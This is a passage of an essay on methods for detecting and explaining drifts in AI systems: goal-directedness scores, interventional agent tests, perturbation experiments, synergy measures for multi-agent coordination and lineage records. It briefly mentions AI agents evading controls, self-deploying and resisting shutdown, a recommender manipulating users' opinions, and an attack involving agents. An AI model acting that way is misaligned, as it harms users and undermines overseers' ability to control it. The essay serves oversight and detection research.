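The method can also search through many possible goals when investigators don't have a particular one in mind, which could help them find targets that developers didn't choose. In the grid, the score from this search stayed high even when the goal was large, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and the search found that narrower goal. But the search may miss the goal that predicts best, so the true score could be higher than the one it finds.

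Investigators may not have to wait for long-term effects. If a system can affect next week's outcome only through tomorrow's state, it must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's outcome.

Calculating the score requires running alternative behaviours in the same environment, so logs of past behaviour are not enough. The choice of what to measure can also distort the score. Any system that behaves without randomness gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so testing whether a language model aims at the text it writes reveals little. If a recommender steers users' opinions and the investigator measures only clicks, the score may be misleadingly low. Two goals that always coincide in the data, like reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level in the video game experiment, get the same score.

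In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and the investigator has to decide which of these to test. It is also hard to separate having a goal from being able to reach it. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that first estimates what an agent can do and then measures how fully it uses those abilities for a task. Measuring groups is harder still, because if each mouse bases its choice on what the other might do, the calculation needed grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

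There seems to be no neutral scale for goal-directedness, but this matters less when an investigator wants to explain a drift. The investigator can apply the same model of goals to, for example, the January and June versions of a system, and a large rise in the score would need explaining whatever the absolute numbers mean. Both versions would have to face the same situations, because two nearly identical agents can get very different scores if they spend their time in different places, as MacDermott and colleagues warn.

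### Changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different consequences, and proposes detecting them by intervening. A test that looks only at results might count a rock as goal-directed if it happens to be the right size to block a pipe. Widening the pipe would show that the rock is not an agent, because it would stay the same size.

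Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with ice on the floor. The mouse chooses left or right and ends up on the side it chose 75 per cent of the time, but otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If the investigator changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75 per cent of the time, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left once it has learned about the change, while a mouse with a fixed habit of turning right will not.

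Further interventions can show what the mouse wants as an end in itself. For example, an investigator can arrange for the mouse to get the cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

The system must have a chance to learn about the change, so investigators have to decide what counts as part of the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will carry on as before, but designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different one. Similarly, a trained model with fixed settings usually won't adapt, but the training process would produce a different model. Investigators who test only the fixed model could therefore miss a process that operates through retraining.

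Kenton and colleagues use the test to question a proposal for safer recommender systems. The proposal would reward a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of actual clicks, so that the recommender would have no reason to change the user. But companies usually build such models from past users' data. If people reacted differently to recommendations, that data would change, which would change the predicted clicks and therefore what the recommender learned to show. So the recommender could still be adapting to how it influences people.

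The test can mislead if investigators model the parts of a system wrongly. In a common training method, a "critic" predicts the reward for each action and an "actor" takes the action that the critic rates highest. If investigators treat only the critic as an agent, they may conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its reward, even though the actor and critic together are.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies every agent and its aims if investigators can alter every relevant cause and effect, the agents respond optimally each time, and several other assumptions hold. Otherwise, it may produce false positives. They apply it to worked examples, but nobody could alter every cause and effect in a service with millions of users.

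### Pushing a system off course

A simpler experiment is to disturb the suspected outcome and see whether it returns. This tendency to return is central to Flint's definition of an optimising system. The experiment requires regular measurements of the outcome in the disturbed group and in a similar group left alone.

Imagine a language-learning app with an AI tutor. Over six months, the share of exercises that involve speaking has fallen from 40 to 25 per cent, although nobody at the company decided to reduce it. Investigators pick some learners at random and raise their share to 45 per cent for a month, then let the tutor choose again. If the gap between these learners and the others shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12, 7.2 and 4.3 over the next three months, it is closing by 40 per cent a month.

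The return alone doesn't show that the AI is responsible, because the learners may prefer writing and steer the tutor back to it. The investigators could therefore repeat the experiment without retraining the tutor. If the gap then closes by only 10 per cent a month, retraining causes most of the return. If it closes just as fast as before, the investigators should look for another cause.

A push can also be so large that the system settles into a different state, or the system can return too slowly for anyone to notice within a few months. Investigators should therefore try pushes of several sizes. Sometimes an accident provides the push, as when OpenAI erased its agents' messages shortly before the Hugging Face attack.

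### Coordination beyond the individual agents

Testing a group for coordination requires separating what its members do together from what they do individually. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a lamp lights up if the coins match. An observer must see both coins to work out whether the lamp is on, because seeing only one gives no information about it. Information that is available only from the parts together is called synergy. If the lamp instead lights up when the first coin lands heads, and the second person turns their coin to match the first, seeing either coin is enough, and the information is redundant.

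In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in groups of agents playing a guessing game. Each agent names a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total keeps overshooting, so they do better if they take on different roles.

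One of Riedl's tests compares how well the group's error predicts its own next value with how well the individual guesses predict it:

score = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here Vₜ is the group's error in round *t*, and Xₖ,ₜ is the guess of agent *k*. I is mutual information, which measures how many bits of information one quantity gives about another. Suppose the error gives 0.5 bits about the next error, and each of ten agents' guesses gives 0.03 bits. The score is then 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which indicates synergy. But if the agents resemble one another and each guess gives 0.1 bits, the score is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, because the sum counts the same information many times. A negative score therefore doesn't rule out coordination.

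Another test measures, for each pair of agents, the information about their next guesses that their current guesses provide together but neither provides alone. Both tests need an ordered record of every agent's action in every round. Short records can make information measures too high, so Riedl compared the results with those from shuffled data. One shuffle mixes up which agent made which guess. Another shifts the agents' guesses in time, which preserves each agent's own pattern but breaks the connection between agents.

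In the main experiment, 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents received plain instructions, 200 received a persona for each agent, and 200 received personas plus advice to think about what the other agents might do. When Riedl pooled the groups, both tests detected synergy in all three conditions. But on the test of group error, only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups gave a significant result at the 5 per cent level, no more than expected by chance. The method can therefore detect a weak tendency across hundreds of groups, but it is poorly suited to showing whether a particular group was coordinating.

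Coordination also didn't guarantee success. The group's next error could be predicted well from sets of three agents only in groups whose agents were advised to think about the others. Yet success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better, perhaps because a group needs a shared direction as well as different roles.

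The investigator makes many of the choices that determine the result. Riedl and Rosas (2026) write in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that the theory does not specify what counts as a part, what the parts should predict, over what time, or how to measure redundancy. A full breakdown is impractical for six or more parts, so researchers often test pairs, which can miss coordination that only appears among three or more. Riedl and Rosas recommend repeating the analysis with different choices to see whether the result holds.

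They regard synergy as a requirement for emergence, and identical parts that act in step can provide only redundant information. This seriously limits the measure's use for safety, because a thousand copies of one model attacking the same website in the same way would show redundancy and little synergy, however much damage they did. Synergy also doesn't show that a group has a goal of its own. Riedl gave the agents their target in the guessing game, so to test for such a goal, investigators who find synergy elsewhere would still have to disturb the group and see what state it returns to.

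### Records of descent

To detect selection, investigators need a record of descent that lists each variant's parent, what changed, when the variant started and stopped running, and how many copies it left. They also have to measure, in both parents and copies, the trait that is changing.

Suppose a company has 100 AI sales agents, of which half offer a discount in 10 per cent of calls and half in 20 per cent. The average is 15 per cent. Three months later it has replaced them all, and the average is 21 per cent. The records show that 80 of the new agents descend from the generous half and 20 from the other half. If the copies had been exact, the average would be

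0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18 per cent

Selection therefore accounts for 3 points of the rise, and changes made during copying account for the other 3. These are the two terms of the Price equation. Without the records, the company would see only the total rise of 6 points. If it responded by changing which agents it copies, it would address only half of the rise.

The company could check this by running a second population in which it chooses at random which agents to copy, like the neutral condition in the simulated market for arithmetic. If discounts rise by about 3 points there too, rewriting the prompts probably causes that part of the increase. The two populations should replace agents equally often, and the company should run each several times, because a single lineage can take over a small population by luck.

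Records of descent can still mislead the company about why some agents are copied more than others, because discounts may only be correlated with the trait that gets agents copied, such as friendliness. To find out, the company would have to change the discounts while keeping the agents' manner the same.

In July 2026, Rana and Singh proposed an "evolvability risk assessment" that includes lineage records. Assessors would check whether a system of AI agents has five properties.

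| Property | What assessors would look for |
|---|---|
| Replication | Agents can create new copies or instances on their own. |
| Inheritance | Prompts, memories, tools, code or other features persist. |
| Variation | Those features change through rewriting, further training, merging or the creation of new tools. |
| Selection pressure | Rewards, test scores, engagement, sales, survival or success at evading controls affect what persists. |
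| Access | Agents can use browsers, cloud computers, robots or an institution's procedures. |

The first four are close to Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, while access affects where the agents could spread and what harm they could do. Developers of high-impact systems would have to keep lineage records for components such as prompts, memories, tools, merged models and reward models. Before release, they would also have to meet conditions such as no unsupervised self-deployment, agent variants that can be revoked, and shutdown tests planned in advance.

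Rana and Singh present no data, and nobody seems to have shown that the assessment predicts which systems will evolve. They call for measurable thresholds, but they don't say how much inheritance or variation would be too much. Many ordinary products already save memories, revise prompts and respond to sales. The five properties are therefore more useful for deciding where to keep records than for deciding that a system is dangerous. The records would still be needed to show that selection is happening.

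### Data that outsiders lack

Outside researchers can send the same questions to a public model every month and save the answers. They can also collect public posts, and can run and alter open models on their own computers. With these methods they can notice many drifts, but can seldom explain them.

For closed models, usually only the developer has the older versions, activations, training data, reward signals, system prompts and results of internal trials. It also holds most of the private conversations and agents' logs. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, depended on OpenAI for transcripts. Only the developer can stop retraining for a random group of users, and records of descent exist only if it decided to keep them before the problem appeared.

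Platforms have records of which posts they showed to whom, which they deleted, and which accounts shared a text privately. Researchers who see only public posts can count how often a text appears, but not how many people saw it and ignored it, so they can't measure how infectious it is. If a text spreads through both a chatbot and a forum, neither company may be able to trace it alone, because each holds only part of the evidence.

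### Investigating an unexplained drift

The investigators of the language app should first check that the fall in speaking exercises is real. A change in labelling could have caused it, so they should apply the same labels to old and new lessons. They should also check whether the mix of learners has changed. Suppose half of all learners are now new, and speaking makes up 10 per cent of their exercises but still 40 per cent of long-standing learners' exercises. The average is then 25 per cent, although nobody's lessons have changed.

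If the drift remains after these checks, investigators can separate changes in the tutor from changes in the learners by giving some of today's learners the version of the tutor from six months ago. Suppose this version chooses speaking for 32 per cent of their exercises, compared with 40 per cent for similar learners six months ago. Changes in the learners then account for about 8 points of the fall, and changes in the tutor for the other 7. When both have moved in the same direction, a loop between them is a plausible explanation, though something else might have caused both changes.

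The investigators can then switch off possible causes one at a time, each for a different random group. They might stop the retraining, clear the tutor's saved notes, or restore an old system prompt. If the company keeps and copies successful prompts, they should use the records of descent at this stage. If several AI agents plan the lessons together, the investigators can block messages between the agents in one group. Blocking messages is likely to be more informative than a test for synergy when there is only one system to study.

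Suppose the drift stops only when retraining stops. The investigators must then guess the process's target. They might notice that learners often skip speaking exercises on trains and in offices, and that training rewards the tutor for completed exercises. The process may therefore be moving towards whatever people can finish in public. To avoid fitting the guess to the result, the investigators should form it from the first four months of data and test its predictions on the last two.

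The company can then stop counting skipped speaking exercises against the tutor for one group of learners, and retrain it. If speaking recovers, the reward for completion was probably driving the fall. Raising the share of speaking exercises, as described earlier, would show whether the share falls again and how quickly. These trials should be small and easy to reverse, since the learners are paying to learn a language.

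The investigators should only then ask whether the process is new, by finding out whether any person, firm or market was already pursuing the target. Internal documents and staff bonuses may show whether a manager wanted fewer speaking exercises. Interviews may show that learners also wanted fewer, in which case the tutor was meeting existing demand. If the company only wanted learners to complete exercises, and learners are dismayed to find that they can't hold a conversation, probably nobody was already pursuing the target.

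Finally, the company could test whether the process would stop or only slow down if humans did the AI's work. It could ask a few human tutors to plan lessons for several months and pay them based on how many exercises their learners complete. If the tutors also drop speaking exercises, but more slowly, AI has probably made an old process faster. If they keep the speaking exercises because they can hear that their learners need the practice, the process looks new, although several months may be too short to tell whether the tutors would eventually drop them too.
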